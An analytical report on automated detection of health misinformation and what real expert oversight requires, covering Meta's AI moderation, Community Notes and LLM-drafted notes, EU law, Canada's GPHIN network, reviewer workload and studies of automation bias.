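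In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that a new system will replace an existing one only after performing better in every test. Experts will still write the rules, check performance and make the most complex decisions, including the final decision on appeals against account closures. In the published results, one system caught twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers had, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The examples cover scams, solicitation and impersonation, but not health claims. Deciding whether a web shop is fake is a different task from deciding whether a mother's account of her son's vaccination claims that the vaccine harmed him.

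Some Meta employees say the transition has gone badly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises interviews that staff gave the Guardian in November. The staff described "skeleton teams", software that misses nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly removed posts that are harder to restore than before. Meta repeated that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people. Both accounts could be right, because the average error rate across all content can fall while moderation of health posts in Portuguese or Arabic gets worse.

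*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks the suppression of reproductive-health information online, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold. This increase may signal more wrongful takedowns, but like a rise in vaccine reports, it doesn't measure them, because more people may have heard of the group and some of the takedowns may have been justified.

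Fewer human reviewers could also make future detectors harder to train. Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals, heise online reported. If models decide most appeals, the company will have fewer human decisions about new slang, treatments and myths.

### Notes written by users

Community Notes began on X, and Meta built its version from X's published code. Any contributor can propose a note with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it. The public sees the note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful.

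The algorithm works out who usually disagrees from past ratings alone. In simplified form, it predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose viewpoints are either +1 or −1, and a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. Nine raters at +1 find a note helpful and one at −1 doesn't. A simple vote would give the note 90%. The algorithm instead gives it a general helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5, which fits both groups because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the tenth rater had also found the note helpful, its general helpfulness would be 1 and its slant 0. Only general helpfulness counts towards publication, so a large majority on one side can't get a note published by itself.

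This protects speakers well against partisan corrections. But the algorithm measures agreement and has no information about whether a note is true. It also represents disagreement on a single scale, which it learns from whatever divides the raters most. A country's raters might divide mainly over a political party, for example, while its conflict over vaccination follows religious lines.

The bigger weakness is that most notes never appear. For *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 30,791 English-language health notes on 25,484 X posts up to August 2025. Of these notes, 87.9% never received enough ratings for a verdict. About 10% were rated helpful and so became visible.

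Half of the posts waited more than 10.4 hours for a first note, and a tenth waited more than 49. The first verdict on a note then took a median of 7.2 more hours. Wu and colleagues give the total as 17.6 hours, apparently by adding the two medians, which only approximates the typical wait. That total also leaves out notes that never got a verdict, and a note with a verdict of "not helpful" stays hidden.

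The Oversight Board cites studies of notes on all subjects on X that found similar problems. In one, 8.3% of notes were published, after an average of 26 hours. Another found an average delay of 65.7 hours. These averages are longer than the medians because a few notes take weeks. A third study found that, of the misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note, 74% never displayed it.

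Published notes can reduce the spread of a misleading post, although some researchers have found that they arrive too late to affect its busiest hours. Meta tries to reach people who have already seen the post by notifying those who shared it or commented on it, but people who only read it get no notification. The Board seriously doubts that notes alone can deal with harmful misinformation.

### Faster notes with language models

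Wu and colleagues tested two ways for a language model to help write notes on posts. In the first, a person supplies the sources and the model writes the note. In the second, the model also searches for and picks the sources. They tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,268 posts, half with a human note that X's raters had found helpful and half with one they had rejected. For the second method, the team limited searches to what the human writer could have found at the time.

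A note passed if its evidence was relevant, it represented that evidence correctly, and it helped the reader. The team used GPT-4.1 to judge the first two criteria and a smaller model it had trained for the purpose to judge the third.

| Note writer | Posts whose human note was rated helpful | Posts whose human note was rejected | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 73% | 6% | 39% |
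| o3, with human sources | 87% | 41% | 64% |
| o3, with its own sources | 92% | 70% | 81% |
| MedGemma 27B, with its own sources | 80% | 59% | 69% |
| Ministral 8B, with its own sources | 44% | 28% | 36% |

The overall human score of 39% is misleadingly low because raters had already rejected half of the human notes. The first column is the fairer comparison, and o3 still did much better than people there. Finding its own sources helped o3 because some of the human sources had little to do with the post. The smallest models did worse than people even on the easier half.

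Model judges may favour text that resembles their own, and OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and o3. But three human annotators, who compared 100 pairs of notes without knowing who had written them, also preferred o3's note 87% of the time. Half of those pairs again included a rejected human note, and the other half included one good enough for X to publish. Even if o3 won all 50 comparisons with rejected notes, it must have won about 37 of the other 50. MedGemma won 62% overall, so it could have won as few as 12 of the comparisons with publishable notes.

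About a quarter of published human notes also failed the checks, usually because the source was irrelevant or the note misrepresented it. One answered a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. It linked to an association page about heart disease in general that didn't mention vaccines. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters reward fluent writing over accuracy. That is plausible, but in this case the raters may have recognised that the claim was absurd, and it is hard to find a page where an organisation denies something it never said.

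A model can shorten the 10.4 hours before somebody writes a note, but not the wait for ratings. In July 2025, X began a trial that lets AI programs submit notes, which human raters must still approve. Seven out of eight health notes are already stuck for lack of ratings, so faster writing could lengthen the queue unless the new notes are good enough for raters to agree on them quickly. Wu and colleagues advise against letting another model approve the notes, although that would remove the delay entirely. They want a person to verify the evidence behind every note, because a fluent mistake about a medicine could hurt someone.

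### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, regulates how platforms enforce the law and their own rules, but it doesn't make false health claims illegal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to public health.

Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post, cuts off its income or suspends an account must give the user a clear and specific reason. It must name the rule, describe the facts it relied on and disclose whether software found the post or made the decision. This addresses hidden demotion. Article 17 doesn't cover notes or labels that leave a post's reach unchanged, so these milder responses carry fewer duties.

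Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and a platform may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". If software alone rejected Camille Hanson's appeal from Portugal, Meta broke this rule. However, the law doesn't set a minimum time per case, so an employee who approves hundreds of a model's recommendations an hour may still count as supervising. Users can also take a dispute to an independent certified body, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

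Article 15 also requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and "possible rate of error". The usefulness of such a rate depends on the denominator the company chooses. YouTube's 2020 results could give an error rate of 50% as a share of appeals or 1.4% as a share of removals.

Meta chose a much larger denominator in its voluntary global figures. It reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in a quarter of 2025. A company that removed 0.18% of all posts and was wrong half the time could report the same figure, and with 200 billion posts it would have made 180 million wrongful removals. Meta's real number may be far lower, but the published figure doesn't rule out one that high. The useful figure for a health agency or a patient group would be the share of removals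 under the health rules that experts found to be wrong when they checked a random sample, reported separately for each language.

### The dispute over quick removal

The case for removing dangerous claims at once is that some can cause harm before a correction appears. In early 2020 hundreds of people in Iran died of methanol poisoning, many of them after hearing that alcohol protected against COVID-19. A platform can restore a wrongly removed post after an appeal, but a note that appears 17 hours late doesn't help someone who has already drunk the methanol. When following a piece of advice could kill a reader the same day, a few wrongful removals seem acceptable.

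One objection to automatic removal is that the posts most similar to a dangerous claim include warnings against it. "Don't drink industrial alcohol, it won't stop the virus" shares most of its words with the rumour. A detector that confuses the two could remove a poison centre's warnings during an emergency. Rumours also spread through private messages, where a platform may be unable to remove them, and people who receive one there may look for a public post that debunks it. Automatic removal therefore needs a detector that very rarely mistakes warnings for rumours, and overall accuracy doesn't measure this.

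The free-expression objection to removal applies even if detection is perfect, because someone still has to judge what is false, and that judgement can change. Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made in February 2021 and stopped in May, when the virus's origin had become a subject of official investigation. Removal also destroys information that others need. Reports of side effects are sometimes wrong about the cause, but an agency can't investigate a pattern in posts that no longer exist. If a platform leaves a post up and adds a correction, readers can see both.

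This argument is persuasive against removing contested claims, but it is weaker against a narrow rule on immediate physical danger because it depends on the correction appearing. On X, only about one in ten health notes becomes visible. A note that stays hidden fails the Board's own test, which requires the least intrusive measure that achieves the purpose.

The best first response to a possibly lethal claim seems to be reducing the post's reach for a few hours while a qualified person checks it. This limits the damage at once, and if the flag was a mistake, the post is delayed rather than lost. The platform would have to tell the speaker, set a deadline for the check and restore the post's reach automatically if the deadline is missed. Letting software remove a post without a prior check is easier to justify when the post is nearly identical to one that a person has already reviewed.

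## What expert oversight consists of

"Expert oversight" can mean anything from a doctor approving every decision to an expert merely being listed on an advisory board. Under a stricter definition, experts oversee a detector to the extent that they decide what it looks for, how it is tested and what is done in response to its output. The table lists eight such decisions.

| Decision | Errors that expert control can catch | Errors that it can't catch |
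|---|---|---|
| Which claims to look for | Listing a contested claim as false | Misreadings of posts about a well-chosen claim |
| Labelling rules | Inconsistent labels for jokes, quotations and personal stories | A detector that doesn't follow the rules |
| Test set | Mistakes on the kinds of post it contains | Mistakes on new slang or a language it lacks |
| Threshold | Far too many false alarms, or far too many misses | Posts that the detector scores confidently and wrongly |
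| Review of uncertain cases | Mistakes where the detector's confidence was low | Mistakes where its confidence was high |
| Checks on random samples | Confident mistakes, and error rates that change over time | Most individual mistakes, because few posts are in the sample |
| Appeals | Wrongful removals that somebody notices and contests | Missed claims, and demotions that nobody knows about |
| Stopping the system | Further harm from a known fault | Harm already done, and faults nobody has found |

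The choice of claims and the labelling rules affect every post, and later reviewers can rarely undo a mistake in them. For example, the opioid list included the abstinence myth, which is partly about values. A careful reviewer who followed the rules would still confirm the posts flagged for it.

The clinical researchers in the opioid study also refined its labelling guidelines, but they had no role after the test data was labelled. An agency that copied this arrangement would get expert advice on designing its detector, but experts would have no control over how it was used.

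The power to stop a system is of little use unless the agency sets a limit in advance and names a person who can act on it. For example, an agency could decide to suspend a published count whenever experts find more than 30 wrong flags in a weekly sample of 100. It would also need another way to do the work while the system is off, or its staff would be reluctant to stop it.

### Six readings of one post

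Experts in one field may all lack the same piece of knowledge. Take an invented post from a forum for people recovering from opioid addiction:

"Two years of liquid handcuffs. Every morning at that window, same as when I was chasing. Dropping 10 a week from 90, so by Christmas I'll finally be clean."

A detector could flag this post for three of the opioid myths: that methadone merely replaces one drug with another, that abstinence is the goal, and that people should take medication only briefly.

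A clinician reading the post would probably notice first that the writer plans to cut a daily methadone dose of 90 mg by 10 mg every week. The first cut is 11% of the dose, but the eighth, from 20 mg to 10 mg, is 50%. Tolerance falls with the dose, so someone who relapses afterwards could die from an amount of heroin they used to survive. The clinician might therefore label the post as harmful and as support for the abstinence myth.

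Someone who has taken methadone would recognise "liquid handcuffs" as patients' slang for having to visit a clinic every day to drink a dose under supervision. Someone who writes this may be complaining about the clinic's rules and might stay on the medicine if they could take doses home. Personal experience can also mislead. Some recovery groups consider people clean only once they have stopped methadone, so a member of such a group might not notice that "finally be clean" expresses a disputed view.

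A reader who knows the local language and services could tell whether clinics there require daily visits, and whether "chasing" means looking for heroin or smoking it. An epidemiologist would learn little from one post, but would want to ask whether a clinic was closing if forty people in the same city began cutting their doses in the same month.

A statistician would ask how many posts like this are in the test set, because a detector can mislabel all of them and still score well if there are only three. A moderator would consider how a flag affects the writer, since closing the account for promoting drug use would cut the writer off from anyone who might suggest reducing the dose more slowly.

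It is better to give each question to the people who can answer it than to combine these readings by majority vote, because three clinicians who don't know the slang would outvote the one patient who does. Patients and local speakers can decide what the writer means, clinicians can decide whether the plan is dangerous, and moderators can decide what to do about it. In this case the agency might record the post as both a personal experience and a dangerous plan, and the platform might leave it up with a link to advice on reducing a dose safely.

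Jung and colleagues recruited all six of their labellers from one clinical research laboratory. These labellers could judge whether a video contradicts medical evidence, but patients might have interpreted some of the personal stories differently.

### Six conditions, tested on Canada's early-warning network

Giving experts a decision on paper doesn't guarantee that they can make it well. Oversight is real only under these conditions:

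- Competence: the reviewers understand the subject, and so do the managers who can overrule them.
- Access: they can read the original text, with enough context to interpret it.
- Time: they have long enough for each case to disagree with the machine.
- Authority: when they overrule a result, the result changes.
- Independence: they don't suffer for reaching an inconvenient conclusion.
- A record: someone writes down what they decided and why.

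Before COVID-19, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which scans the world's news for the Public Health Agency of Canada, met some of these conditions but not others. It used older software than today's language models, but it divided the work much as newer systems do. The *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) describes the network.

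GPHIN collected about 7,000 articles a day. Its software grouped duplicates, translated articles and scored their relevance to filter out false matches, such as reports of "Bieber Fever" along a concert tour. The software automatically published the highest-scoring articles and discarded the lowest-scoring ones, which left about 3,500 a day for analysts to read.

The analysts had the skills and access they needed. Several had medical degrees, and others had trained in fields such as nursing, toxicology and computer science. Together they knew nine languages, so they could check a translation against the original and judge whether a local newspaper was reliable.

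Competence was weaker among senior managers, some of whom were directly responsible for GPHIN but could not explain what its alerts were for or who received them. An alert was an email about a single article, sent to nearly 1,000 subscribers, more than half of them outside Canada.

GPHIN's analysts had little time to review each article. Staffing fell from the equivalent of 16.4 full-time staff in 2010–11 to 10.9 in 2019–20. Eleven analysts working 37.5 hours a week would have had about one minute for each of the 24,500 articles that arrived in a week, even if they had done nothing else. GPHIN's analysts also had to produce a daily report and cope with software that sometimes froze. Their technical adviser had left in 2017, and the agency had not hired another.

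Nobody was on duty from midnight on Friday until 2 p.m. on Sunday. An analyst found the first news of pneumonia in Wuhan at 10:30 p.m. on Monday 30 December 2019. If the news had appeared early on a Saturday, analysts might not have seen it for a day and a half.

The analysts could overrule the software, but they lost the authority to send alerts. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021) found that the agency issued between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018. The agency then began requiring senior management's approval and issued only one alert in 2019. It issued two in 2020, according to the GPHIN Review Panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021).

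The drop in alerts could have meant fewer false alarms. The panel learned of three recent alerts that analysts had recommended but managers had not issued. Managers had good reasons in two of the cases. New information contradicted one report, and local health authorities had already announced the other event. A director general stopped the third alert without giving a reason. Three cases can't explain the whole drop, but they show why managers should have to write their reasons down.

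There were no written procedures for alerts until autumn 2020. The auditor dates the change in approval to 2018, while the panel dates it to early 2019 and could find no formal instruction that would settle the date. The new procedures moved approval down to the director of the office that runs GPHIN, who decides after hearing a short justification. They make it clearer who decides, but a spoken justification leaves no record unless someone writes it down.

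The evidence on independence is less clear. Some leaders worried that other countries would read an alert as the Canadian government's official position. That diplomatic concern is reasonable but unrelated to whether an outbreak is real. The panel did not establish that this worry caused the drop in alerts.

GPHIN included the Wuhan outbreak in its daily report on 31 December, and the agency's leaders began to act on 1 January. The panel found no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak earlier. But the daily report went only to Canadian officials, and GPHIN never issued an alert about the virus. Officials told the auditor that the analysts had not proposed one and that other sources had already spread the news. The analysts may have given up proposing alerts after a year in which almost none went out, though neither inquiry established this.

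The more serious failure came after detection. The agency produced five rapid risk assessments of the virus, and the first four rated its impact as low. It raised the rating to high only on 16 March 2020, when Canada had 401 confirmed cases. The assessments used a method that was still being piloted and did not consider the risk of a pandemic.

The agency also assigned risk assessment to teams by disease or by how the disease spread, so a disease of unknown origin could have no team responsible for it. An on-call medical officer had once covered such cases, but that programme no longer existed. Skilled readers at the start of the process could not make up for the lack of a responsible team.

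GPHIN was also hard to repair. Developers had made hundreds of fixes and improvements since autumn 2018, but by 2021 the agency had installed none of them because it planned to move the system to a new platform. The move would have taken GPHIN offline for about five working days, which the agency did not want during a pandemic. The panel questioned this reason, since the faults were older than the pandemic. An agency that can't go a week without a system will find it hard to shut it down when it goes wrong.

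Language models could ease some of the pressure on a team like this by translating articles and drafting the daily report, but they would not have changed who could send an alert or who had to assess the risk.

### How many hours experts would need

The opioid pipeline passed 70,777 uncertain labels to GPT-4o. If an agency sent them to experts instead, the review would take between about 440 and 3,500 hours. Experts in the study needed about three minutes to check a video for all eight myths, so the total depends on how many videos the labels came from. The review would take about 440 hours if the pipeline had deferred all eight labels for each video, which would mean 8,847 videos, and about 3,500 hours if every label came from a different video.

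| What experts review | Videos | Hours at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every recommended video | 164,085 | 8,200 |
| All deferred labels, one per video | 70,777 | 3,540 |
| All deferred labels, eight per video | 8,847 | 440 |
| Every video flagged as supporting a myth, if that is 1% | 1,641 | 82 |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 50 |

Deferred videos may take longer than three minutes each to check. That average came from a set that included irrelevant videos, which experts could often dismiss without watching to the end. If each deferred video took ten minutes, the upper figure for the deferred labels would rise to about 11,800 hours. Having two experts check each video would double all the hours in the table.

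The experts' availability is a tighter limit than their cost. The study's six labellers did about 39 hours of work in total over nearly three months, alongside their jobs. At that pace, even 440 hours would take almost three years, and 3,540 hours would take more than 22. An agency that plans to send uncertain cases to experts therefore needs to hire people for the work or send far fewer cases.

Reviewing all the deferred labels would also leave unchecked the other 1.24 million, which the small models decided alone. If 1% of those were wrong, about 12,400 mistakes would remain. A random sample of 1,000 videos would contain about 7,600 of these labels, including about 76 mistakes. Reviewing the sample would take experts 50 hours and reveal the problem, but it would correct only those 76 labels.

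To count the videos that contain each myth, experts' time is better spent reviewing the random sample, plus extra flagged videos for the rarest myths. A platform that wants to remove videos needs a person to check every flag first. If 1% of the videos were flagged, checking all of them and reviewing the random sample would take about 130 hours, or three and a half weeks for one full-time expert. Reviewing every uncertain label would take much longer, because most of the work would be on labels that would never lead to a removal.

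### What laws and proposals require

The European Union's AI Act sets out the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

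These duties probably don't apply to systems that detect health claims. The list of high-risk uses covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. It doesn't include content moderation or monitoring public posts for health claims. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommendation systems of the largest social networks, but the final law left them out. Software that diagnoses individual patients can be high-risk as a medical device, but a detector that counts posts isn't a medical device.

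The classification depends on what an organisation uses a model for. If a health service used the same language model to decide which emergency callers get an ambulance first, that use would be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples to help companies and regulators classify their systems.

Even for systems that the law does cover, the duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the duties for listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. For platforms, the Digital Services Act matters more at present because its requirement that qualified staff supervise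 decisions on complaints already applies.

Adopting Article 14 voluntarily would be a good start for a health agency. But the article doesn't require anyone to read a sample of the posts that a detector didn't flag, and it doesn't set a minimum review time per case. GPHIN's analysts could already interpret and override their software, so Article 14 would have done little to fix the network's main problems.

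WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health isn't binding, but it covers more of the process. It recommends a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help evaluate a system, and people supervise it at agreed points before and after the algorithm runs. This would give patients a say in the labelling rules as well as a right to complain afterwards.

WHO's 2014 guidance on early warning defines an "alert" as an event that someone has verified and assessed for risk, and that needs a response. By that definition, GPHIN's alerts were only signals. Labelling the emails "unverified signal" might have reassured managers who feared that an alert would look like an official Canadian position.

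Two American physicians, Terry Adirim and Amy Molten, put more emphasis on who is affected by AI's errors. In a 2026 commentary in the *American Journal of Public Health*, reported in CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, they argue that agencies are adopting AI haphazardly and without adequate vetting. They call for common governance, with separate validation, community involvement and safeguards for different populations, such as children, rural residents and people with disabilities.

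The demand for separate validation of each group is well founded, since an overall score can hide a detector's failure on one group. But having two experts check every video would take about 250 hours if each of eight groups had a test set of 310 videos. A harder problem is that posts often don't reveal whether the writer is a child, lives in the countryside or has a disability. Agencies could start with differences they can observe, such as language, and recruit volunteers from other groups to supply and label examples.

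*Artificial intelligence and infodemic management* (Cianciulli, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for managing infodemics, which are large volumes of true and false information that spread during an outbreak. The framework has four components in sequence: data, AI analysis, interpretation by public-health experts, and decisions by institutions. Rules on equity, ethics, transparency, accountability and law apply to all four. The team developed the framework from 63 studies and describes it as preliminary because nobody has formally validated it.

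The framework usefully separates interpreting a signal from deciding how to respond to it, two tasks that require different skills and authority. Canada had people doing both jobs before COVID-19, but the connection between them was weak. The GPHIN panel therefore recommended a central risk assessment office that would exchange information with the analysts. It also wanted GPHIN's reports to state how much analysis each item had received, so readers could tell an unchecked news story from an event that experts had assessed.

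## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Review improves a detector's labels only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a detector labels 950 of 1,000 posts correctly. A reviewer checks them all, catches half of the 50 mistakes and wrongly changes 3% of the correct labels. The reviewer removes 25 mistakes and adds about 29, so the labels get slightly worse. If the detector had labeled only 800 posts correctly, the same reviewer would have removed 100 mistakes and added 24.

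Automation bias, alert fatigue and loss of skill can each lower the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention as false alarms accumulate. Loss of skill happens when people rely on a machine for so long that they get worse at doing the task themselves. The evidence on automation bias is much better than on the other two.

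### Reviewing labels that a model suggested

The experiment closest to health surveillance used conversations about COVID-19 vaccination that New York City's health department helped organise in 2022. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label 200 excerpts with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

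When workers did not see GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority chose only 40% of them. When workers saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81–87%, and telling them that the labels came from AI made little difference. Workers who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident. The number of excerpts labeled with the theme of basing decisions on data rose from 4 to 19, which could change a health department's view of what persuades people to get vaccinated.

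The workers weren't necessarily wrong to follow GPT-4, because the themes are open to interpretation and their labels could only be checked against other workers' opinions. But their labels were no longer useful for testing GPT-4, whose average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions.

An agency that uses expert labels to correct a count could have the same problem. In the earlier example, experts who had not seen the detector's labels found 25 posts that supported the myth among 1,000 randomly chosen posts. The detector flagged 34 posts, 14 of them wrongly, and missed 5 of the 25. If the experts had seen the detector's labels, accepted 7 of the wrong flags and overlooked 3 of the missed posts, they would have recorded 29 supporting posts. The detector's precision would have appeared to be 79% instead of 59%, and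 the corrected share of posts supporting the myth would have been 2.5% instead of 2.1%.

Reviewers catch some kinds of mistake much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for companies' greenhouse-gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted errors. The workers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures from the wrong cell, but only 31% of figures that broke a rule in the instructions, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

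Language models also make more mistakes when a category depends on a rule, so reviewers may be least reliable in the categories where a detector makes the most errors. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so workers may have missed some errors because the rules were difficult rather than because they trusted the AI. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't improve accuracy. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

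Wrong labels can also mislead ordinary readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, in some cases with a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5. The model called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but its checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by people did. The model also called four true headlines false, and belief in those fell by about 13 percentage points.

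The lack of benefit is now mainly of historical interest, because ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines and current models can search for recent news. The harm from wrong labels is more likely to apply to health claims. If a platform labels a correct warning about a drug as false, some readers will probably stop believing the warning. But these participants weren't responsible for checking anything, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a trained reviewer would make the same mistake.

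### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Medical training only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

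Newer trials with language models have found smaller effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult a model. According to Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with error-free advice. Part of that gap is help that the doctors given wrong advice didn't get, so the wrong advice may have lowered their accuracy by less than 14 points compared with working alone.

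*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology on 16 questions each, which they answered first alone and then with an answer and sources from a language model. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was initially right and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer.

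Those 17 cases are 35% of the ones in which the model could have misled a doctor who was right, but only 2% of all 736 decisions. Published rates of automation bias can therefore differ greatly depending on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and automation bias occurred in 7% of all assessments. AI advice led them to reverse 38 correct judgements and only 29 wrong ones.

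Reviewers also miss errors without deferring to the machine. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that a model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings of lung tissue. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those readings, but in 81 of those 93 they had made the same mistake without AI. Warning them about automation bias could have helped with only the other 12. Similarly, a detector and the person who checks it may both misread a sarcastic post in an unfamiliar dialect.

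Another skin-disease study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors on different tasks. Wrong AI advice considerably lowered the public's accuracy, while the doctors benefited from AI whether or not it was right. This is weaker evidence that doctors resist wrong advice than it seems, because their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they rarely had a correct answer to give up.

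People may also be more careful in their own jobs than in an experiment. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias when experts did a task that they perform at work. Most doctors don't normally judge strangers' posts, so clinicians who review health claims may do worse than these specialists did in their own field. They also can't settle many disputed labels with a laboratory test. Staff who verify outbreak reports have an advantage because they can phone a clinic for information that the model didn't have.

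### False alarms and tired reviewers

Automation bias makes reviewers accept wrong flags, but they can also dismiss correct ones because of alert fatigue. In Shanghai's search for unexplained pneumonia, investigators followed up about 1,700 flags in a year and confirmed no cases. Staff could reasonably expect the next flag to be false too, and might then check a correct one less carefully. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

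There seems to be little direct evidence on how false alarms affect people who review health posts. Research on aviation, medicine and the military offers some guidance. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, concluded that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. Under time pressure, the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* followed wrong advice no more often than before, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth. An agency can't work out from either finding how many false alarms a reviewer can handle in a day.

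An analyst who has seen hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a serious one, but still trust the model when it gives the next report a low threat level.

### What happened to endoscopists' skills

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI to detect growths in late 2021. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the technology was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, over 1,400 in total.

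Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made this objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on days without AI, which would be easier to reverse. A later editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes research by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring.

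Searching the bowel without AI help is more like reading unflagged posts or raw news for signs of an outbreak than like judging a post that a detector has already flagged. A study from the MIT Media Lab looked at a task closer to judging health claims. According to the lab's Adam Conner-Simons, people who relied on AI to check news became worse at spotting misinformation without it. If professional reviewers lost skill in the same way, their unaided labels would become a poorer test of the detector.

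### Review methods and the evidence for them

Reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the model's. Xu and colleagues found that both doctors and the public did worse when they saw wrong AI advice first. But in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 doctors, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, which is not a significant difference. The first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

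The two results are compatible if the order matters mainly when the model is wrong. The model that Everett and colleagues used was usually right, so early advice did the doctors little harm. Everett and colleagues also noticed that when doctors answered first, the model seemed to copy them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. The model should therefore produce its answer without access to the reviewer's.

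Having reviewers judge a post before they see the detector's label saves no reading time, so doing this for every flagged post would take many staff hours. But it is essential for the random samples that an agency uses to measure the detector's errors, because the reviewers' labels have to be independent of the detector's.

Showing the source passage instead of a verdict lets a reviewer check the evidence. For a post, this could mean highlighting the words that led to the flag and showing the medical guidance they appear to contradict. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the model answered 93% of questions correctly when most doctors thought at least one source supported its answer, and 66% when they didn't. The sources were therefore useful for judging when to trust the model.

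However, the same sources could make a wrong answer convincing. Doctors who were initially right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and doctors already persuaded by the model's answer may have judged the sources generously. A safer design would show reviewers the source passage and ask what it supports before revealing the model's label.

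Explanations written by a model are a less dependable remedy. In Xu and colleagues' study, the public's accuracy fell by 21.1 percentage points when a wrong answer came with a language model's explanation, compared with 14.6 for a wrong answer alone. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that step-by-step reasoning improved the accuracy of 101 radiologists by 7.2% over the answer alone. An agency should test explanations on its own reviewers before adding them.

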